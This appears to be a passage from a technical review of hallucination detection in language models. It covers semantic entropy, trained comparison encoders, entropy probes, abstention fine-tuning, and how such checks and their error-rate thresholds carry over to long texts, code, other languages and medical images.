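A more common problem is a reference that is less specific than the answers. If the reference for the BSkyB question is "1998", a judge may accept both "1998" and "1 October 1998". The encoder then learns to match them, which is an improvement on bidirectional entailment. But the judge may also accept "5 March 1998" because the year is right, and the encoder would then learn to match it with "1 October 1998", even though the dates conflict. The encoder can similarly learn to ignore invented history given alongside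 the name Canberra, which is helpful if the system returns only the name but harmful if the user also sees the history.

The judge's mistakes add other bad pairs to the encoder's training data. Suppose six of ten answers to a question are right and the judge also passes one wrong answer. The seven answers labelled right form 21 matching pairs, and six of those (29%) match the wrong answer with a right one. If the judge instead rejects one of the six right answers, five answers are labelled right and five wrong. These form 25 mismatched pairs, and five of those (20%) label two right answers as different.

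Hoche and colleagues left pairs of wrong answers out of the training data because two answers can be wrong in different ways and so may not match. They argue that the encoder should still work on wrong answers because it learns whether answers agree, not whether they are true. Their only evidence is one example, in which two sentences that name Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.980 and two that name Paris have 0.975. But the sentences in each pair use the same words in a different order, and the example doesn't show whether the encoder separates Madrid from Rome. If the encoder placed different wrong answers close together, a consistency check would miss their disagreement. The results on new datasets make a severe failure of this kind unlikely, but measuring how often it happens would require labelled pairs of wrong answers.

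### Results on unfamiliar models and datasets

The researchers tested the encoder on six models and six datasets, none of which had contributed training data. Three models answered questions from each of three text datasets, and the other three answered questions from each of three image datasets, giving 18 combinations of model and dataset. In seven existing scores, the researchers replaced the comparison step with the encoder, except in token entropy, where they used the encoder to give more weight to important words. AUROC rose in 120 of the 126 comparisons. Three of the six losses were for versions of kernel language entropy on one image dataset, and three were for token entropy on HotpotQA.

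The 126 comparisons are far from independent because they use the same encoder and sampled answers, but the gains were large as well as frequent. Semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 on average, and the best score from 0.682 to 0.759. Most of the improvement for semantic entropy came from TriviaQA and another text dataset, WebQuestions, where it rose from 0.488 to 0.719.

These starting points are unusually low. The answers had no length limit, which entailment models handle poorly, and the comparison didn't include a prompted language model like the one Farquhar and colleagues used. Comparing the same encoder before and after training is a fairer measure of what training adds. Its AUROC was 0.679 before training, 0.742 after training without the question, and 0.759 after training with it. Most of the gain therefore came from the pairs, and the question added a small but consistent amount.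 Training five other encoders instead gave AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.759, so the choice of encoder mattered little.

Training lowered the average similarity of answers that differ only in the key fact from 0.91 to 0.45. The system merges answers whose similarity is above 0.5, so it probably still merges a good number of these by mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, but it would also split more answers with the same meaning, since a full sentence and a bare name giving the same answer had an average similarity of only 0.57. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 in their main results to avoid tuning on the test data. A developer with labelled pairs from another source could reasonably choose a higher threshold.

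A model, Llama-3.1-70B, also labelled the test data. Because a different judge labelled the training data, the encoder can't gain by copying that judge's quirks. However, both judges compared answers with short references, so both may miss an invented detail that the reference doesn't mention. An encoder that ignored the detail would then score better than an entailment model that flagged it. Hoche and colleagues report no human check of either judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if people marked the full answers.

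### Earlier classifiers with borrowed labels

Researchers had already used correctness labels to train entailment models. In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) wanted to check whether a passage supports the answer a question-answering model has taken from it. Their system rewrites the question and answer as a statement, which becomes the hypothesis. It also rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense alone, and uses that as the premise. They labelled the pair as entailment if the answer was correct according to the dataset.

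The training data came from Natural Questions, and the tests used that dataset and four others. Entailment models trained only on ordinary entailment data did poorly at this task. Training on the converted pairs brought them up to about the level of the question-answering model's own confidence. Combining the two signals worked best, raising the word-overlap score of the answers from 81.6 to 87.1 when the system answered only the 20% of questions with the highest confidence.

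Chen and colleagues' labels describe whether an answer is correct, but the classifier needs to learn how two texts are related. In one of their examples, the model was asked who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place* and correctly answered Ted Danson. The sentence it relied on says only that Danson plays Michael, not that Michael is the bad guy, so it doesn't entail the answer. Chen and colleagues noticed such cases when they checked predictions by hand, but the automatic labels counted them as entailment, so the model trained on them learned to accept answers with missing evidence. Hoche and colleagues' labels have a similar flaw, because they also describe whether an answer is correct.

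Another approach is to have a large model label that relation directly. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used models of different sizes to generate about 1.4 million summaries of news articles. A 540-billion-parameter teacher model judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. They then trained a smaller student model on these labels and on existing entailment data. The student's average AUROC on five sets of summaries was 87.8 (out of 100), compared with 82.7 without the new labels and 84.9 for the teacher.

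A student can outperform its teacher because the teacher's random mistakes don't form a pattern that the student can learn. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to specialisation instead, since the student learned only this task, from many examples. They also found that filtering out doubtful labels made the remaining ones more accurate but didn't improve the student, which suggests that many of the discarded mistakes had done little harm.

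The way training examples are made can matter more than the accuracy of their labels. Earlier methods produced inconsistent summaries by altering ones that people wrote, for instance by swapping names. Gekhman and colleagues compared the methods using 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and added the same entailment data to each set. On summaries of articles similar to the training ones, Falsesum, the best of the older methods, scored 87.8 and TrueTeacher scored 87.9. On articles from another source, Falsesum scored 75.4 and TrueTeacher 86.0, while a model trained without synthetic data scored 85.0. Testing only on similar articles would have missed the gap between Falsesum and TrueTeacher. The model trained on altered summaries had probably learned to recognise the alterations.

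Later work has mostly refined the synthetic data. According to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), MiniCheck trains small models on artificial examples that require them to combine facts from several sentences, and it outperforms GPT-4 on some benchmarks. *FactCG* (2025) builds its examples from chains of related facts and does significantly better than MiniCheck with the same underlying model. The gains are smaller when the test data come from a different source. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a version of MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 67.3 to 86.4 on claims generated the same way. On Fin-Fact, an outside dataset, it rose from 53.1 to 60.7. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested on two existing health datasets and gained at most 1.9 points on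 one and 4.9 on the other.

All these classifiers check claims against a document. A consistency check could use one to compare sampled answers, but the classifier's scores on documents don't measure how well it would do that.

### Using semantic entropy as the label

Unlike the models described so far, which learn to compare texts, a semantic entropy probe learns to predict the result of the comparison. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) compute semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, with ten samples each, and divide the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a question's group from the language model's hidden state while it produces a single answer. Training requires no reference answers, and the trained probe needs no extra samples or comparison classifier.

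The probe can predict before the model has generated anything, with only slightly lower accuracy. Its predictions also change with what the model can work out. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

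The natural alternative to an entropy probe is a probe trained on whether answers are correct. On new questions from the training datasets, neither was clearly better. Average differences ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probes. On datasets that weren't used in training, the entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

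Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden state may reflect it more directly than it reflects agreement with an outside reference. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that don't help elsewhere, such as recognising a subject on which the model does badly. Entropy probes can learn shortcuts too. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few distinct answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe for Llama 2 7B did well on BioASQ partly by recognising these questions.

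More recent results are less favourable to entropy probes on familiar data. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared seven detectors on four question-answering datasets and three models. The entropy probe had the lowest AUROC in all 12 combinations, 2 to 8 points below a correctness probe that also reads a single token. GPT-5 mini labelled the answers for both training and testing, so the other detectors could have gained a little by learning its mistakes. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 mini agreed with 95.3% of human labels on another dataset. A correctness probe is probably the better choice when there are enough correctness labels from the intended task, which leaves entropy probes for unfamiliar questions or tasks without enough labels.

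An entropy probe also inherits the comparison classifier's errors. Kossen and colleagues used an entailment model to label short answers and GPT-3.5 to label longer ones. If the classifier separates answers because some contain extra detail, the probe learns to associate a tendency to add detail with high entropy. The finished system no longer compares answers, so developers have to audit the groupings that produced the training labels to find the cause. Semantic entropy is also low for errors that the model repeats, so the probe learns not to flag them.

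### How well learned detectors transfer

Farquhar and colleagues had already found that their baseline classifier did worse on unfamiliar questions. They used correctness labels to train it to predict from the model's final hidden state whether an answer was correct, and its AUROC fell when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, outperformed the classifier whether the datasets were the same or different.

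Later studies disagree about how large the drop is. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors trained on either RAGTruth or SQuAD fail on the other, and attributes this to cues specific to each dataset. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports the same problem within medicine. A detector for BioMistral-7B trained on artificial questions about medical abstracts had an AUROC of 0.95 on similar questions, 0.74 on expert-labelled questions of the same kind, and 0.50 and 0.47 on two sets of exam questions.

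By contrast, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on any one of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open performed above chance on the other two. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained a detector on TriviaQA and tested it on DROP, where models answer from a passage. The detector's AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen, and the reported average implies about 0.61 for Llama.

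The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open all test recall of facts, while exam questions and questions about an abstract require different skills. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on three parts of another dataset, HaluEval. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so including a task in the training data did not guarantee good detection on the same task in another dataset. Since even two sets of medical questions can differ this much, results from one dataset are weak evidence about another.

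How well a detector transfers between models depends on its input. In *CHORD* (2026), probes trained on the hidden states of one 8-billion-parameter model fell to near chance on those of another, and semantic entropy probes did no better than the rest. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found almost no loss, usually 0.02 to 0.04, when probes checked text that other models had written. Both results can hold if the second study's probes still used the same model's hidden states and only the text changed. Different models encode information differently in their hidden states, so Hoche and colleagues' encoder has an advantage in using only the text of the question and answer. Trained on Llama's answers, it improved the scores for six other models.

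### Teaching the model itself to abstain

Semantic entropy labels can also train the answering model to say "I don't know" by itself. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. They computed semantic entropy for 2,000 training questions from each dataset. The target response was "I don't know the answer." for questions with entropy above a threshold, and the model's own low-temperature answer, whether right or wrong, for the rest.

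To measure the result, they combined wrong answers and lost right answers in one number, the accuracy-engagement distance. If a model gets $C$ of $D$ questions right and $I$ wrong and declines the rest, the distance is

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

A lower distance is better. A model that answers every question has a distance equal to its error rate, and one that declines every question has a distance of 0.71. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong has a distance of 0.40. If training makes it decline 25 of the questions it got wrong and 5 of those it got right, the distance falls to 0.34.

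The labels were computed twice, once with an entailment model (DeBERTa) as the comparison classifier and once with a prompted Llama 3 70B. The table gives the average distances for each set of labels and for a model trained to abstain on questions it had answered wrongly.

| Setting | Original model | Entropy labels, DeBERTa | Entropy labels, Llama 3 70B | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
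| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.469 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.508 |
| Full sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.411 | 0.364 | 0.399 |
| Full sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.438 |

With short answers, the two classifiers gave similar results. With full sentences, the DeBERTa labels made the model worse than before training, while the Llama labels improved it. Both classifiers compared the same sampled answers, so the difference came from the comparison step. The cause is probably false splits, which raise the entropy of questions the model can answer and so teach it to decline them. Tjandra and colleagues had tried nine thresholds for each classifier and kept the best, so choosing another threshold from that range wouldn't have fixed the problem.

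The improvement with full sentences is small. One weakness of the measurement is that the original Llama 3 8B Instruct graded answers from fine-tuned versions of itself, marking them right or wrong by comparing them with references. Tjandra and colleagues also found that the original model did best in some individual experiments.

A classifier error is harder to undo here than in an ordinary consistency check. Developers can replace a faulty classifier or change its threshold in minutes, but they have to retrain a model that has learned to decline answerable questions. They can still certify the model's error rate by having people mark a random sample of its answers. The usual binomial bound applies because the trained model is a fixed rule for selecting which questions to answer.

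### Finding inherited errors

A student model tends to learn its teacher's systematic mistakes but not its random ones. If the teacher occasionally misjudges dates, the correct examples outweigh the mistakes. If it accepts any date with the right year, the student learns that as a rule. More training data from the same teacher reinforces the rule, and a test set labelled by that teacher counts the resulting errors as correct.

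Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers and find that 300 differ in meaning. The teacher wrongly labels 30 of these as the same, all because of conflicting dates, and makes no other mistakes. The student repeats those 30 mistakes and wrongly merges 10 more pairs. Its rate of wrong merges is 3.7% (10 of 270) when measured against the teacher's labels, but 13.3% (40 of 300) against the human labels. A system that relied on the 3.7% figure would answer many more questions than it should when the samples disagree about a date.

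Scoring the teacher on the same human labels shows where the mistakes come from. If the student and the teacher fail on the same pairs, the training labels need fixing, perhaps with a clearer prompt or more detailed references. If the student fails where the teacher is right, it may need more examples or a different threshold. The annotators also have to label pairs on which the two models agree, since any shared mistakes will be among those.

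The human sample should come from questions not used in training, and ideally from a different dataset, since synthetic data can look excellent on familiar material. *InFi-Check* (2026) follows part of this advice. Its fact-checking classifier was trained on 15,660 machine-made examples, and its test set has 519 human-verified examples based on separate documents. A check of the synthetic errors found 95% agreement that they were valid, which is reassuring, but a student could still learn a rule from the remaining 5% if they followed a pattern.

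For an encoder like Hoche and colleagues', the sample also needs pairs that give the same wrong answer in different words and pairs that give two different wrong answers, because the training data contain neither.

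## Moving the check to long texts, code, images and other languages

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from short English questions with one short answer. For a biography, a computer program or a question about a scan, developers first have to decide what counts as "the same answer". Their choice affects the comparison step and the labels used to set the threshold.

### Long texts

Two biographies of the same person can agree on some points and conflict on others, so a single yes-or-no comparison doesn't suit them. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't work either because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, one sample may describe the person's family and the next their profession, and so the samples differ even if the model knows all the facts.

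Their solution is to turn each claim into questions with short answers:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
4. The comparison classifier groups the three replies and the original claim by meaning, and the program computes the discrete semantic entropy of these four texts.
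5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

In long texts, a short reply and a full claim count as the same answer if they agree on the point in question. Strict bidirectional entailment would often treat them as different, because the reply "Leeds" doesn't entail "She was born in Leeds in 1952". Farquhar and colleagues therefore used the looser "non-defeating" rule, which requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction. Under this rule, a vague reply such as "England" would also match the claim, even if the claim named the wrong city.

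"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, and a manual check found 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But once the 20% of claims rated most likely to be false were rejected, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

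Writing the questions was the main source of error, because the questions sometimes missed obvious parts of a claim. Suppose only the year is false in "She was born in Leeds in 1952". If one question asks for the year and gets three different replies, none of them 1952, its entropy is 1.39 nats. If the other five questions have zero entropy, the average across all six is only 0.23 nats. A true claim could easily score as high if one of its questions were vague enough to have several right answers.

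The entropy also doesn't show whether the replies support the claim. If all three replies agree but contradict the claim, the four texts (the claim and the replies) split three to one and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If two replies support the claim and one differs, the split and the entropy are the same. A self-consistency score would distinguish these cases because it is the share of replies that support the claim, which is zero in the first case and two-thirds in the second.

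Including the earlier text in the prompt is another weakness, because a false claim there can make later mistakes more consistent, as Chakrabarti found. The method also takes a lot of computation. At 18 replies per claim, checking the 21 one-paragraph biographies took 2,700 replies.

A system that checks claims can delete the suspect ones and keep the rest, rather than withhold the whole text. Atabuzzaman and colleagues' 2026 system does this for image descriptions. After the deletions, the false discovery rate is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

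Calibration is harder for long texts because claims from the same text aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. If 150 kept claims from 150 different texts were all true, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 2.0%. If they came from 21 texts, and all the claims in each text were right or wrong together, the bound would be 13.3%. Real texts fall between these extremes, so developers should count texts instead of claims, or use one random claim from each text.

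Farquhar and colleagues expected similar methods to work for summaries. Two accurate summaries can select different facts, so the system would again have to compare them claim by claim. But a summary comes with its source document, and checking each claim against that is more direct. In Manakul and colleagues' tests on biographies, a reference text also worked better than extra samples. The task is still hard with the document available. The detectors in *Grounding Probes* did much worse on summaries than on question answering.

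### Code

For code, two programs give "the same answer" if they produce the same output for the same input, so a computer can compare them by running both. Comparing their text is unreliable because programs that look completely different can do the same thing, while changing one character can alter what a program does.

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* uses this idea to label programs as right or wrong. The researchers took programming problems with reference solutions and generated inputs by fuzzing. This technique from security testing starts with random inputs and alters them to reach more parts of a program. They paired each input with the reference solution's output to form a unit test, and collected at least 600 tests per problem.

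A generated program $\hat y$ counts as correct if

$$P(\hat y(u) = v) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $u$ is the input of a randomly generated test and $v$ is the expected output. The tolerance $\alpha$ is the share of tests that a "correct" program may fail. In most of the experiments it was 35%, which is very lenient.

Because the true pass rate is unknown, the researchers calculate a 95% lower confidence bound on it, using the binomial distribution. They add tests until the bound reaches $1-\alpha$ or they have run 150 tests. If a program passes all of its first $n$ tests, the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, so seven passes in a row are enough when the tolerance $\alpha$ is 35%, while a 10% tolerance would take 29.

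The selection rule accepts a program if the average log-probability of its tokens meets a threshold. To certify a threshold, the algorithm bounds the share of accepted programs labelled wrong, then adds 5 percentage points to the bound to allow for wrong programs that pass the tests by luck. The tests determine which programs are labelled wrong, and the score doesn't depend on a comparison classifier. A consistency check could instead run several sampled programs on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs. This would work for new requests without a reference solution, but programs with the same bug would still be grouped together.

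The proof assumes that the number of tests is fixed before the labels are calculated. If the same tests both determine that number and grade the program, checking the bound after every test gives a wrong program extra chances to be accepted. A program with a true pass rate just under 65% would have about a 7% chance of being accepted within 12 tests, instead of the intended maximum of 5%. This probably barely weakens the overall guarantee, since the 5-point allowance would be large enough even if every accepted program were wrong.

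When GPT-4o answered every problem in a version of the APPS dataset, 43.1% of its programs were wrong. With a target error rate of 30% and a confidence level of 90%, the system answered 33.7% of problems and got 22.4% of those wrong. Without the 5-point allowance, it answered 46.3% of problems, but its error rate exceeded the target too often. With exact-match labels, it answered almost none.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how quickly coverage can fall as the target gets stricter. It was wrong on 23.4% of problems when it answered them all.

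| Target error rate | Achieved error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

A small calibration set can reduce coverage even when the model already meets the target error rate. On a version of HumanEval, GPT-4o was wrong on 20.7% of all problems, below the 30% target, but the system answered only 16.4% of them. With about 130 calibration problems, the upper bound on the error rate for answering everything is about 30%, and the allowance raises it to about 35%, which exceeds the target.

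In another experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate on a version of MBPP fell from 49.1% to 14.5%, with 57.6% coverage. The score also included the program's results on additional tests. Fuzzing gets the expected outputs from a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a user's new request. In practice, the system would need tests from the user or another model.

### What limited tests do to the labels

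Because of the tolerance, many programs labelled correct have bugs. In one comparison, 48.3% of GPT-4o's programs passed every test, but 57.7% counted as correct with a tolerance of 30%. About one in six "correct" programs had therefore failed at least one test. One of these, a program that simulates a table-tennis queue, simplified the rules and missed some unusual cases.

Too few tests can also make correct programs look wrong. A program that passes all 21 of its tests has a lower bound of only 86.7% on its pass rate, so with a 10% tolerance it would fail even if it were perfect. This reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The paper attributes better coverage to its larger test sets, but on APPS with a 35% tolerance, coverage was 33.9% when each problem was limited to 21 tests and 33.7% without the limit. The extra tests would matter more with a stricter tolerance.

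Tests that miss an important case are more dangerous, because wrong programs then count as right. One problem gives a list of zeros and ones and asks which zero to change to make the longest run of ones. If several zeros tie, the program should return the position of the last one. GPT-4o's program ignored this rule, so tests without ties wouldn't reveal the mistake. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests.

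Adding generated tests to the original APPS tests lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 51.5% to 48.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 52.6% to 48.0%. Between 6% and 9% of the programs that had passed the original tests therefore failed at least one generated test.

The guarantee also covers only the kinds of problems that developers can test. The researchers removed 1,274 of the 10,000 APPS problems because the problem or its solution contained errors, and another 307 because fuzzing didn't work on them. If programs that are hard to fuzz are also hard to write, the remaining problems will make the model look more reliable than it is.

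### Other languages

A semantic consistency check works in another language only if the comparison classifier and the judge can both recognise when two answers in that language mean the same thing. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested the check in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The researchers translated three sets of about 2,500 factual questions, which asked for a place's capital, country or official language, and drew 20 answers to each question from four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy and the average AUROC of semantic entropy.

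| Language | Capitals: accuracy | Capitals: AUROC | Countries: accuracy | Countries: AUROC | Official languages: accuracy | Official languages: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.77 | 81% | 0.68 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 | 51% | 0.68 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 34% | 0.70 | 41% | 0.69 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 28% | 0.70 | 31% | 0.66 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 27% | 0.70 | 38% | 0.69 |

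The researchers conclude that detector performance falls much less than model accuracy. On questions about official languages, semantic entropy did rank answers about equally well in every language, but the conclusion is less convincing for questions about capitals. From English to Urdu, accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC by 12. Since an AUROC of 0.50 is chance, semantic entropy lost 12 of the 21 points by which it had exceeded chance in English.

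The error rate can change between languages even when the AUROC doesn't. The models were wrong on 23% of the English questions about capitals and 74% of the Urdu ones. By Kotte's formula, even with a perfect score for detecting errors, they would have to decline at least 14% of the English questions and 71% of the Urdu ones to bring the error rate on the rest down to 10%.

The study also used multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities, where semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.62 in English and 0.56 in Bengali. The models gave a letter and a short explanation, and the encoder compared the whole response. That probably made the comparison worse, since two responses can choose the same letter for different reasons. Comparing only the letters would have avoided this.

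Spelling can affect the score and the labels in the same way. The researchers marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer. This rule agreed with human judgement for about 95% of English answers and 88% of answers in the other languages. Most of the mistakes in those languages were correct answers marked wrong because of a different spelling, such as two Bengali versions of "Kingstown". If the encoder also separated those spellings, the test would count a false alarm as a detected error. The encoder's grouping threshold was the same in all five languages, so developers should check it separately for each one.

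Detectors trained on the model's internal states did better than semantic entropy when their training and test questions were in the same language. But a detector trained on English questions about capitals had an average AUROC of only 0.62 in German, 0.54 in Hindi, 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages raised these figures to between 0.67 and 0.72.

The paper explains the failure with an example in which an internal signal is around −5 for wrong English answers and 5 for right ones, but around 10 for wrong Urdu answers and −10 for right ones. A threshold of zero separates right from wrong answers perfectly in each language, but the English rule treats values above zero as right, so it misclassifies almost every Urdu answer. Semantic entropy can't fail in quite this way because it isn't trained on labelled answers, but someone still has to choose its threshold.

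### Questions about images

For questions about images, the comparison classifier still compares text, but the system can vary the image as well as the random seed. Gautam and colleagues' HEDGE framework samples equal numbers of answers from the original image and from slightly distorted copies. The distortions include rotation of up to 10 degrees, shifts, colour changes and added noise. The researchers tested it on 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images. A language model graded one low-temperature answer to each question against a reference.

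They computed ordinary semantic entropy from the original image's answers. They also tested an existing score, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), which uses both sets. If $s$ contains each meaning's share of the answers to the original image and $s'$ its share for the distorted copies, the score is

$$\text{VASE} = H\big(\operatorname{softmax}(s + (s - s'))\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy and softmax converts the numbers into positive shares that sum to one. The table gives AUROC with ten distorted copies, an entailment model as the comparison classifier, and the default prompt.

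| Model | Radiology: semantic entropy | Radiology: VASE | Endoscopy: semantic entropy | Endoscopy: VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Med-Gemma | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

Gautam and colleagues consider VASE the most robust score overall, and with some prompts it gained up to about 0.06. But in these results, the choice of model and dataset mattered far more than the distorted images, and the prompt mattered too. For Qwen2.5-VL on radiology images, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.776 when the model answered in short clinical phrases and 0.706 when it answered in a sentence.

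The VASE formula doesn't always fit the paper's explanation that unstable answers are a sign of hallucination. Suppose eight of ten answers to the original image are "polyp" and two are "ulcer". If the answers to the distorted copies split the same way, VASE is 0.65. If they split five to five, VASE falls to 0.54, although the answers have become less stable. The lower score might be justified because an answer that changes with the image at least depends on it, whereas a model could guess "polyp" from the question alone. If all the original answers agree, however, a new answer from a distorted copy raises the score from zero.

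Distorted copies are most useful when the system can draw very few samples. With a single sample from the original image, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.50. VASE can still compare that answer with one from a distorted copy, and its AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on radiology images was about 0.59 to 0.75, depending on the prompt and the comparison classifier. The scores improved little beyond 10 to 15 samples each from the original and distorted images.

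### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Sometimes the old threshold doesn't make sense on the new task. Ten sampled answers can have an entropy of up to 2.30 nats, but the four texts in the biography method can reach only 1.39. With a threshold of 1.5 nats from the first task, every claim in the second would pass.

Even when the scale is the same, the guarantee depends on the accepted calibration answers being a random sample of the answers that users will receive. If users start asking harder questions, the sample no longer represents those answers, and adding more of the old questions won't help. The code paper acknowledges this limit on its own guarantee. The same limit explains why Kotte's thresholds usually failed on harder datasets.

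Error rates can differ widely between question sets. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), four small models were wrong on 2.5% of school science questions, 74% of real Google queries and 93% of questions about common misconceptions. The test used only 50 questions from each set, and automatic labelling may have exaggerated the differences, but the first two rates are still useful for an example.

Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for both science questions and Google queries. Developers calibrate it on 900 science questions and 100 Google queries, but users ask equal numbers of each.

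| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 science, 100 Google | 813 | 39 | 85% | 4.5% |
| 500 science, 500 Google | 556 | 153 | 71% | 21.6% |

The model, the score and the threshold are the same in both rows, and the score separates right from wrong answers equally well. The false discovery rate is nearly five times as high only because more of the questions are hard. Coverage also falls, which developers can notice without labelling any answers. But the error rate can rise while coverage stays steady if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer each time it is asked a new question.

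Cherif's pooled results also show that answers with high self-consistency scores can often be wrong. Of the eighth with the highest scores, 36% were wrong.

If only the mix of question types changes, setting a separate threshold for each type can preserve the guarantee. If the error rate is at most 10% for science questions and at most 10% for Google queries, it is at most 10% for any mix of the two. Each group needs enough labelled answers, and developers have to divide the permitted chance of failure between the groups. Separate thresholds don't protect against a new kind of question or a change within a group, such as Google queries about more recent events.

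### What to relabel and remeasure

The work needed before reusing a check depends on what has changed. A new kind of output usually requires new correctness labels and auditing the comparison classifier.

| Change | New labels | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of questions | Whether accepted answers are right, for each kind of question | Error rate and coverage for each kind |
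| Long texts | Whether claims are true, and whether the generated questions cover them | Error rate among the claims kept, allowing for claims from the same text |
| Code | Whether programs that passed the tests also work on extra tests or after review by a programmer | Share of wrong programs that pass, at the chosen tolerance |
| New language | Whether answers match and whether they are right, as judged by fluent speakers | False splits, false merges and the judge's mistakes |
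| Images | Whether answers fit the image, as judged by people qualified to read it | Error rate for each model and prompt, with the same distortions as in use |

Developers can start by testing the old threshold on the new task. They chose it before seeing any of the new labels, so they can apply the binomial bound without correcting for multiple tests. With a 10% target error rate and 95% confidence, the threshold passes if people find at most 4 errors in a random sample of 100 accepted answers. If they find 5 or more, the developers need to choose a new threshold and test it on fresh labels.
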